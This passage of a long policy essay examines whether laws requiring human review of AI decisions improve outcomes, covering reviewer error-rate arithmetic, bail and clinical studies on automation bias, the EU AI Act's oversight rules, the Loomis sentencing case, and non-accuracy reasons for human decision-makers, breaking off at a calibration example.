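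A deliberate choice can still be a bad one. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment, and its success rate fell sharply. The residents knew what the alternative was and rejected it. Their choice didn't rest on an outdated assumption, but it left more defective pipes in the ground for longer.

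AI-specific rules can also become leftovers. The French law of 1978 was effectively an AI-specific rule, and legislators have been adapting its descendants to newer technology ever since. California's SB 947 shares its central idea, a ban on relying solely on a machine, whether or not the drafters had the European text in mind. But they also included the duty to corroborate, which applies when a human does take part. The European Commission warned in the early 1990s that people might defer to machines, but the directive it was drafting contained no such duty.

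## Measuring whether the required human improves decisions

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. The usual defense of review is that a person can catch an AI system's mistakes, but reviewers also sometimes overturn correct outputs.

### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of the system's errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors the reviewer misses come to *e*(1 − *d*), and the errors the reviewer introduces come to (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

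*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*, which is the case when

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 percent of the errors and overturns 3 percent of the correct outputs. The threshold is then 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7 percent. The table shows what happens when this reviewer checks 10,000 decisions from a weaker system and 10,000 from a stronger one.

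| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 270 | 870 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 294 | 414 |

Review cuts the weaker system's error rate from 10 percent to 8.7 percent but raises the stronger system's from 2 percent to about 4.1 percent. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the stronger system makes fewer errors for the reviewer to correct and produces more correct outputs that the reviewer can wrongly change.

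The result can reverse when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose an error the reviewer misses does five times as much harm as a wrongful override. A hospital might weigh them this way if its system's errors are mostly missed tumors and a wrongful override usually means an unnecessary second scan. The threshold is then *f* / (5*d* + *f*), or about 1.5 percent. At a 2 percent error rate, the 200 errors do 1,000 units of harm without review. With review, the 120 missed errors do 600 units and the 294 wrongful overrides do 294, for a total of 894. Review therefore reduces total harm, even though it doubles the number of mistakes.

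The effect of requiring a person to check every output can therefore change even if the rule stays the same. The rule might improve decisions when the legislature passes it and make them worse once a better model arrives. It might help again when firms start using the system for higher-stakes decisions, or on people unlike those in its training data. Evidence for or against the rule becomes outdated when firms replace the system it came from.

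The formula treats the reviewer's skill as fixed, which may overstate the value of review. A reviewer who has reason to keep looking when they find a mistake in every tenth output may stop when they find one in every fiftieth. If *d* and *f* both fall to zero, the reviewer approves everything, and the rule's only effect is the cost of the reviewer's salary. An average error rate also doesn't distinguish rare, irreversible failures from other errors.

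### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

Researchers have studied these questions most closely in bail hearings, where US judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In many places, the law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. That makes the decision a prediction, which is easier to score than most legal judgments.

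Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on a dataset of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear in court, so "crime" in the results mostly means failure to appear. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released from this group failed to appear.

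Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because outcomes exist only for defendants whom a judge released. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that is missing from the data, so jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released ones with similar records.

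Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Cases were assigned more or less at random, depending on which judge was on duty, so both groups heard similar defendants. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0 percent of defendants and reduced crime by 18.7 percent. By jailing people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction while jailing only an additional 6.3 percent. This comparison doesn't require a guess about how jailed defendants would have behaved, because it only involves jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released.

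For their best-known estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues did have to make such a guess. They assigned jailed defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. In a simulation in which the algorithm ranked every defendant, crime fell by up to 24.8 percent with no change in the number jailed, or the number jailed fell by up to 42.0 percent with no increase in crime. The results were broadly similar even when they assumed that judges had a lot of useful information that was not in the data. They said they did not intend the figures as a case for letting algorithms decide.

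These results are now mainly of historical interest. The data are more than a decade old, and the study compared judges working alone with an algorithm working alone. The disputed rules usually give a human authority over the algorithm, so comparing an algorithm alone with a judge who can override it would be more useful.

### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made that comparison using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. They overrode 18 percent of recommendations overall, 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

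An override can reflect a judge's values as well as skill, because some judges would like to release more people. To isolate skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again) with the rate the algorithm would have produced while releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved from differences between judges, extrapolating to what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given risk score. Without such estimates, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly.

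Using this method, they estimated that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. But 10 percent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and were more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

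The estimates are too imprecise to reliably identify the best judges and let only them override. The strong and weak judges also had similar demographics, party affiliations and years of experience, though fewer of the strong ones had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the facts that the strong ones use.

The study tested a fairly cursory form of review, in which judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, usually asked the defendant nothing and finished in under five minutes. A judge who had half an hour and questioned the defendant might do better. The results are therefore good evidence against this city's form of review, but weaker evidence against human review of bail decisions in general.

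### What randomized trials of risk scores found

A randomized trial in Wisconsin was less favorable to algorithms. A judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, in a random selection of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai 2024) found that the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with an algorithm made them less accurate. The mid-Atlantic study may have reached a different result because it used a different score and measured release rather than cash bail decisions.

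An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and that its recommendations might be too severe unless a jurisdiction considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. The value of following the score therefore depends on how people weigh the harms, as in the hospital example. *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on a newer trial in Utah, includes these weights in its method. It compares the expected value of decisions made by a judge alone, a judge with the score and the score alone, so two jurisdictions with different priorities could reach different conclusions from the same data.

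*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One reason may be that judges respond to the risk of blame as well as to information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

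Public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Human review can also change who suffers from errors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, and some judges also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of a jail or prison sentence from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor ones. An audit of the algorithm alone would not have detected this disparity, because it came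 from how judges used the output.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers more tasks than bail. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks such as classifying images and spotting fake reviews. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

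On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision, as most laws on human review require.

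A test of whether to require a human should usually compare a human using the AI with the AI alone. A software company can truthfully say that its product makes doctors more accurate, because doctors who use it do better than doctors working alone. Requiring a doctor to stay in charge of the product can still make diagnoses worse than the product's own.

One experiment in the analysis held the AI's accuracy constant at 73 percent and changed the task. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People who identified birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. They must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors to cut its error rate from 27 percent to 10 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging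 when to trust the AI. If so, the case for human review weakens as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and the reviewers are more likely to be worse at the task than the AI.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their averages are weak evidence about current systems. Results also varied greatly between experiments. The finding that results depend on whether the human or the AI is better at the task seems more likely to hold for new systems than the averages do, but it still needs testing in workplaces, where people do the same job for years.

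Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment had a single session of about 30 trials and never told participants whether they were right. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave this feedback. Results tended to be better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its outputs (*g* = 0.30, against −0.31 for explanations without feedback). The 0.30 estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies might explain the better results.

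Reviewers also get little feedback in many of the jobs these laws cover. A bail judge may hear about someone they wrongly released but will never find out that they wrongly jailed someone. Lenders who turn away reliable borrowers and employers who reject good applicants don't find out either. It is hard for reviewers to improve, and for researchers to evaluate them, when no one sees what would have happened if the person had been released, given the loan or hired.

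### Automation bias among clinicians

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, reduces the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and can make the reviewer less accurate than they would be alone. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* summarizes an older study that gave pathologists an algorithm for distinguishing types of liver cancer. Their accuracy rose when the algorithm was right and fell when it was wrong, evidently because some of them abandoned their own correct diagnoses.

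In 2023, Wang and colleagues ran a randomized crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. This percentage covers only the errors that remained, so the AI may still have prevented many others.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial, which randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups and gave them six written cases. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but the researchers had planted errors in half of one group's recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the other. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of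 training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. But the training did not enable the doctors to make up for the planted errors.

Reviewers may also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The comparison was not randomized, and the patients or the workload may have changed. If using the AI did cause the decline, a reviewer who passes a test when a system is introduced may fail it a few months later.

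### Green's case against oversight duties

Ben Green thinks laws requiring human review can do harm even when the reviewers introduce few errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgment about a particular output, so his criticism also covers people in the loop.

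He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, while the vast majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably. Promising a human overseer still makes a controversial system look safe, so agencies can adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, the agencies and their suppliers can blame the employee who approved the output.

The error formula takes the system's error rate as given, but Green's argument implies that a review requirement can raise that rate by letting worse systems into use. A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of a system's errors may not improve decisions overall if the agency would have rejected the system without a reviewer.

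His evidence is stronger on whether reviewers perform well than on whether their presence leads agencies to adopt bad systems. To test the second claim, it would help to compare what similar agencies bought with and without a review requirement. But the incentive is plausible. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by saying a system has a human in the loop, without explaining what that human does.

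Green proposes that an agency justify both the algorithm and its human oversight in writing, rather than remove the humans and leave the algorithm in charge. The agency may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, no matter who reviews its outputs. It must also show that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It must then publish the justification, and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

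Green's proposal would force agencies to measure whether human oversight improves decisions, which most current policies assume. But an approval based on one version of a system can quickly become outdated, so agencies would have to repeat the measurements after major updates. Collecting the evidence also takes time, and if the existing human process is slow or biased, it continues to harm people in the meantime. Green wrote about governments, and his demand for public approval would be harder to apply to a private lender or employer.

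### Can better design rescue human review?

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory that gives four conditions for effective oversight: overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly.

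In workshops on what oversight feels like, people with expertise in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops involved only four groups and collected opinions, so they don't show that the preferred methods catch more errors. But the results do suggest that telling people to check every output is a poor instruction when they have many to review.

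More time would help only if reviewers can consult something besides the AI's output, as SB 947's duty to corroborate requires. Authority matters too. If nurses expect trouble for overriding an algorithm, they will correct fewer of its errors, however well they understand it. AB 2575, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, addressed that problem.

The most promising change may be to have reviewers form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Baum and Laux distinguish people who reach a judgment separately from a machine from people who think through its output, and note that a person's value as a check often depends on this difference. To see how much independence can achieve, suppose an AI errs in 2 percent of cases and a person who has not seen its answer errs in 10 percent. When they disagree, a second person, who also errs in 10 percent of cases, decides without knowing which answer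 came from the AI.

If all the errors are independent, this procedure corrects 81 percent of the AI's errors and overturns only 1 percent of its correct outputs. The error rate falls from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent, even though each person errs five times as often as the AI. The procedure requires a full human reading of every case and a second reading of nearly 12 percent of them. Real errors are rarely independent, because a blurry scan is hard for everyone, so the actual gain would be smaller. If the AI's error rate is below about 1.2 percent, even this procedure increases errors.

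Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in real breast cancer screening clinics. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to one in which an AI helped decide whether a scan needed one reader or two. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI procedure found 29 percent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, with no significant rise in false alarms. Radiologists also saw the AI's assessment, so their readings were not fully independent. The trial shows that people and AI can work well together in a carefully designed process. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary.

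If people can blame every failure of human review on poor design, no evidence will ever count against it. The design reply is a good defense of a law only if the law requires good design, or at least checks for it. A law that merely requires a human to take part will tend to produce the cheapest review.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act describes what the human must be able to do in more detail than most laws. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer summarizes it, the overseers must know what the system can and can't do, interpret its output and guard against automation bias. They must also be able to reject any output and shut the system down. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. High-risk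 uses include employment decisions, credit assessment, education and the administration of justice.

For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. This is close to the independent second reading described above.

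An overseer who steps in only when something looks wrong can be useful even where case-by-case review does harm. If such a person corrects 10 percent of a system's errors and wrongly overturns one correct output in a thousand, oversight reduces errors whenever the system's error rate is above about 1 percent. This overseer would therefore slightly improve a system with a 2 percent error rate. The reviewer in the first example corrected four times as many errors but doubled that system's error rate. Article 14 allows this lighter kind of oversight, but a rule that requires someone to decide every case afresh would exclude it.

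The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a companion to the data package that would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as lifts or toys, the date is August 2, 2028. The European Commission says the delay will help ensure that technical standards and other support are ready first, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

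The delay could be useful if regulators spend it working out how to tell real oversight from a formal sign-off. The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are a step in this direction. Bauer reports that, under the draft, a high-risk system stays in that category if the person added to the process can't overturn its output.

### How to measure compliance

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the subject, argues that regulators can easily observe procedures but not capability. An inspector can confirm that a company appointed an overseer and held a training course, but neither fact shows that the overseer would notice a mistake.

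Override counts are only slightly better. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying users about how often they override or follow the AI. An override rate near zero suggests that users approve recommendations without checking them, unless the system is nearly always right. But the judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 18 percent of recommendations, and most would have done better by overriding at random.

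A direct test would mix cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work, including some in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The share of planted errors that reviewers correct is an estimate of *d*, and the share of correct outputs that they overturn is an estimate of *f*. About 100 planted errors would measure a 40 percent correction rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. Measuring a 3 percent rate of wrongful overrides to within 1 point would take about 1,100 correct outputs. A large bank could collect that many in a few weeks, while a small clinic might have to pool its results with others.

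The company would have to remove the planted cases before they affected anyone. It would also have to keep them rare, because reviewers who see an error every few minutes will be more alert than usual. And it would still need the system's error rate, which it could estimate by having experts judge a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided.

Experts can't supply the right answer for decisions about bail, credit or hiring, because nobody knows how the rejected person would have behaved. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. A court could release some low-risk defendants it would otherwise have held, but it can't ethically jail people at random to test its judges. Where such experiments are unacceptable, comparisons between lenient and strict decision-makers may be the best evidence available.

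Article 14 sets no minimum for any of these numbers. A regulator could start by publishing weights for different errors, then using them to test whether the overseer reduces total harm compared with the system running alone. An overseer who fails that test could still have the training and authority the Act requires, so a company could comply with the law even if its human oversight made decisions worse.

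## Weighing reasons for a human decision-maker other than accuracy

Suppose an AI system makes some decision at least as accurately as the people who make it now. There may still be other reasons to require a human, such as giving people a hearing or someone to hold responsible. Perhaps only a human can satisfy some of these reasons, but an AI might satisfy the rest if the law added an appeal, an explanation or an owner who answers for the results.

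Criminal sentencing, for example, combines a prediction, a moral judgment and a severe penalty. An AI might be better than a judge at predicting who will reoffend, but that prediction doesn't determine how much punishment an offender deserves.

### Eric Loomis and the risk score

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report in which COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated Loomis a high risk. The judge cited its scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

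Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He could not check how COMPAS had produced the scores, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret, and the scores relied on data about groups of offenders. As Huq recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that COMPAS used only public records and information Loomis had supplied, which he could deny or explain. But being able to challenge the inputs doesn't let a defendant dispute how much weight the tool gave each one.

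In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that include the scores to warn judges about the tool's limits. Loomis's sentence stood, partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS, which nobody could check. The ruling guarantees defendants a human judge, but not that the score has no influence on the sentence.

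The right to a jury covers only part of sentencing. Huq reasons that if the Sixth Amendment stops a judge from taking a jury's place, it must also stop a machine from doing so. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the US Supreme Court extended the right to any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. But the judge usually chooses the sentence within the legal range without a jury. Loomis had no jury because he pleaded guilty, as most convicted defendants in the United States do.

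Courts have since adopted more direct limits on AI. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Guidance in England and Wales holds judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may not replace judges, however far the technology develops. These rules may differ more than they appear to. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) found that courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and China interpret and apply shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" very differently.

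Huq asks whether anything justifies a general right to a human decision when the state punishes people or grants them benefits. He points out that people design every AI tool and choose its data and purpose, so humans are always involved to some extent. The right therefore means something only if it guarantees human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. He concludes that no reason supports such a general right, which still allows for human decisions in particular cases.

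### Being heard

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in 1978 that adjudication is distinctive because it lets the affected person present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, has argued that legal procedure shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) apply this to AI, noting that a hearing before a machine may not give people this respect if the machine computes without contemplating what it receives.

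A hearing can also correct mistakes. Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, which comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person examined the result.

Huq doubts that speaking to a human has enough value in itself to support a right. The US right to counsel mainly protects a defendant's choice of lawyer, who then does most of the talking. A human hearing can also be humiliating, because a powerful stranger who may dislike the defendant ranks them in a few minutes and airs their flaws in public. An impersonal machine might spare people some of that humiliation.

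Huq's example of counsel shows that defendants can let someone else speak for them, but the lawyer is still trying to persuade a human judge, so the example supports less than he needs. Huq also admits in a footnote that he has no complete answer to people who think the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation. He just doesn't find their view compelling. Anyone who does still has a reason for a human hearing, and Huq's argument doesn't rebut it.

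Huq's reply to cases like Catherine Taylor's is stronger. If everyone the machine refuses can appeal to a human, people with bad claims, whom Huq calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", will appeal too. The reviewer can't reliably tell them from the Catherines, whose claims are good, and wealthier or better-informed people may be more likely to appeal. Human review will then correct some errors and add others. Huq would rather correct the underlying data or redesign the tool, which would help everyone the tool affects.

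Huq also gives the example of federal sentencing guidelines, which used to work like a simple algorithm, turning the offense and the offender's record into a range of sentences that judges had to follow. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and one study that Huq cites found that differences between judges then doubled. A defendant could receive an extra six months because of which judge heard the case. More variation isn't always worse, since judges may have been responding to relevant differences between offenders, but Huq also cites evidence that racial disparities between similar offenders grew.

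Still, improving the database next year won't get Taylor housing this year. Appeals and system-wide repairs also work well together, because successful appeals show which records are wrong. This argument requires a hearing that can change the result, which an AI could provide if it were able to consider new facts.

Some defendants accept the facts and want mercy. Huq argues that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. That is true of any particular act of mercy, but a legislature may still want someone with the power to show mercy to consider every sentence. An AI could apply a rule for reducing sentences, but people who value mercy as a free choice would probably not accept this as a substitute.

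### Receiving reasons

Reasons let a defendant see whether a sentence is lawful and what to challenge on appeal. They also commit the judge to a principle. A judge who adds a year because the victim was elderly will have to explain why the next offender with an elderly victim doesn't get the same increase. COMPAS gave Loomis a risk level, but no explanation he could test in this way.

Huq objects that governments often act without giving reasons. The Supreme Court refuses most appeals without explanation, and legislatures change people's rights without having to justify each change. He also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, supplied earlier by the people who chose what the tool would predict and which data it would use.

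Neither point applies well to sentencing. US federal law requires judges to state in open court their reasons for the particular sentence, so the general lack of explanations elsewhere is irrelevant. The designers' choices explain why a tool considers previous convictions, but not why one man should serve six years when another serves four.

Software could provide that explanation by listing the facts that raised a score and the changes that would have lowered it. A human is therefore unnecessary if the defendant needs only an accurate account of the decision. However, it is difficult to make that account accurate, especially for systems that write their own explanations.

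### Being judged as an individual

Loomis also complained that COMPAS judged him by the behavior of other people. Most of us think punishment should depend on what a person did rather than on how often similar people reoffend.

Huq replies that human judgment relies on generalizations too. A judge who believes that young men with several convictions usually reoffend is using an informal statistic. An AI can also take individual facts into account. Huq sees no general objection to basing predictions on evidence about populations, which already supports laws on seat belts and vaccination.

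He finds a better version of the complaint in the philosopher Martin Smith's work. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on that basis that it is blue now, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen had been red, the friend's belief would have changed and the owner's would not. An error by the friend would need an explanation, such as color blindness, while an error by the owner would just be bad luck.

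If a court convicted people because most others with their profile were guilty, its verdict would be the same whether or not the defendant had committed the crime, so such verdicts would give nobody a reason to obey the law. Huq accepts that this loss of deterrence matters when a court decides what someone did. But he regards deterrence as the state's interest rather than the defendant's, and notes that governments mostly use AI tools to make predictions.

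He dismisses the defendant's interest too quickly. Someone convicted because of a profile has a personal complaint that no choice they made could have protected them. This matters for sentencing because a sentence usually reflects both the past offense and the future risk. Statistics may be good enough for assessing the risk, but judging the offense requires evidence about this defendant.

Even so, the complaint is about the kind of evidence used, and a human judge doesn't guarantee individual evidence, since a judge may go by the defendant's neighborhood. An AI that reads witness statements is using individual evidence.

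### Answerability and misplaced blame

Software can produce a reason for a decision, but nobody can fire it, shame it or vote it out. A judge who sends someone to prison faces the defendant and signs the order, and in states that elect judges, such as Wisconsin, voters can remove the judge.

Human judges are less answerable than this suggests. In the United States, they are almost completely immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, and they answer mainly through appeals and published reasons. A higher court could review an AI's sentences in much the same way. The law could also name an official who must explain the system, compensate people for its errors and suspend it when it fails. But that official would answer for the system as a whole and might know nothing about a particular defendant. This may be enough for parking fines, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think that imprisonment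 requires someone to take personal responsibility for each sentence.

Requiring a human decision-maker can also make answerability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), describes how people close to an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

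A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates the risk. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Investigators faulted the software, Uber's safety practices, and the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She did have a duty to watch the road, but she was the only party to face criminal charges for a failure with several causes.

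Having a human make a decision adds accountability only if that person has enough information, time and authority to decide differently. The trial judge in the Loomis case had the authority to ignore COMPAS but lacked the information to explain its scores. A judge who relied heavily on those scores would be taking responsibility for a calculation that only the company behind COMPAS understood.

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders containing serious errors after their staff had used AI to help draft them. Both judges explained to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee what had gone wrong and described new checks in their offices. Their signatures had not prevented the errors, but the judges could control how their staff used AI, so it was fair to ask them for an explanation.

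### Judgment by someone who could stand in one's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment even where machines are more accurate. They argue that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to judgment too. A juror who votes to convict knows that they could one day be the defendant. On this view, being judged by fellow citizens is a form of self-rule.

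Their main example is the criminal jury. They concede that juries were not created for the sake of role reversal, but consider it one of the best reasons to keep them. Neither an explanation nor an appeal to another machine can satisfy this requirement, because an AI can't go to prison. This reason for requiring a human depends more directly than any other on what the decision-maker is.

It is harder to show that role reversal should be decisive. A wealthy judge may run almost no risk of facing the charges that poor defendants face. US immigration judges are citizens, so they do not face the deportation they can order. If role reversal is essential, immigration courts have been illegitimate all along. If it is only desirable, greater consistency or shorter waits for trial might outweigh it.

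Citizens might also partly satisfy the requirement by voting for a sentencing system that could later sentence them. Mandatory minimum sentences already work somewhat like this, since legislators set a penalty and the judge can't go below it. But voters approve a rule for everyone without having to look at anyone in particular. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson care about the act of judgment itself, so a general vote would not fully replace that act.

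Their argument is strongest when the community condemns someone, as in a criminal trial. It gives little reason to require a human to calculate a tax refund. Because it appeals to democratic self-rule, it would need a further argument to cover a private employer's decisions.

### Rights to a better decision and to contest one

Huq himself argues that governments shouldn't use a machine where no measurable quantity tracks what they want to know, or where the decision calls for a morally charged judgment. In sentencing, software could then predict reoffending but not decide how much punishment someone deserves. Judges would keep a large part of their work, even though defendants would have no general right to a human decision-maker.

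Within those limits, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. A mix of lawsuits and regulation could enforce it. In statistics, a score that predicts reoffending is well calibrated if, for example, about 60 percent of the people it rates at a 60 percent risk go on to reoffend. The right has to require more than this, because a calibrated score can still lead to very different treatment of different groups.

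Suppose a score labels people either high risk or low risk. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those labeled high risk reoffend, as do 10 percent of those labeled low risk. In the first group, 400 people reoffend, so the score must label 600 people high risk, including 240 who won't reoffend. In the second group, 200 people reoffend, so the score must label 200 high risk, including 80 who won't.

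| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| People who don't | 600 | 800 |
| Labeled high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Labeled high risk but don't reoffend | 240 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labeled high risk | 40% | 10% |

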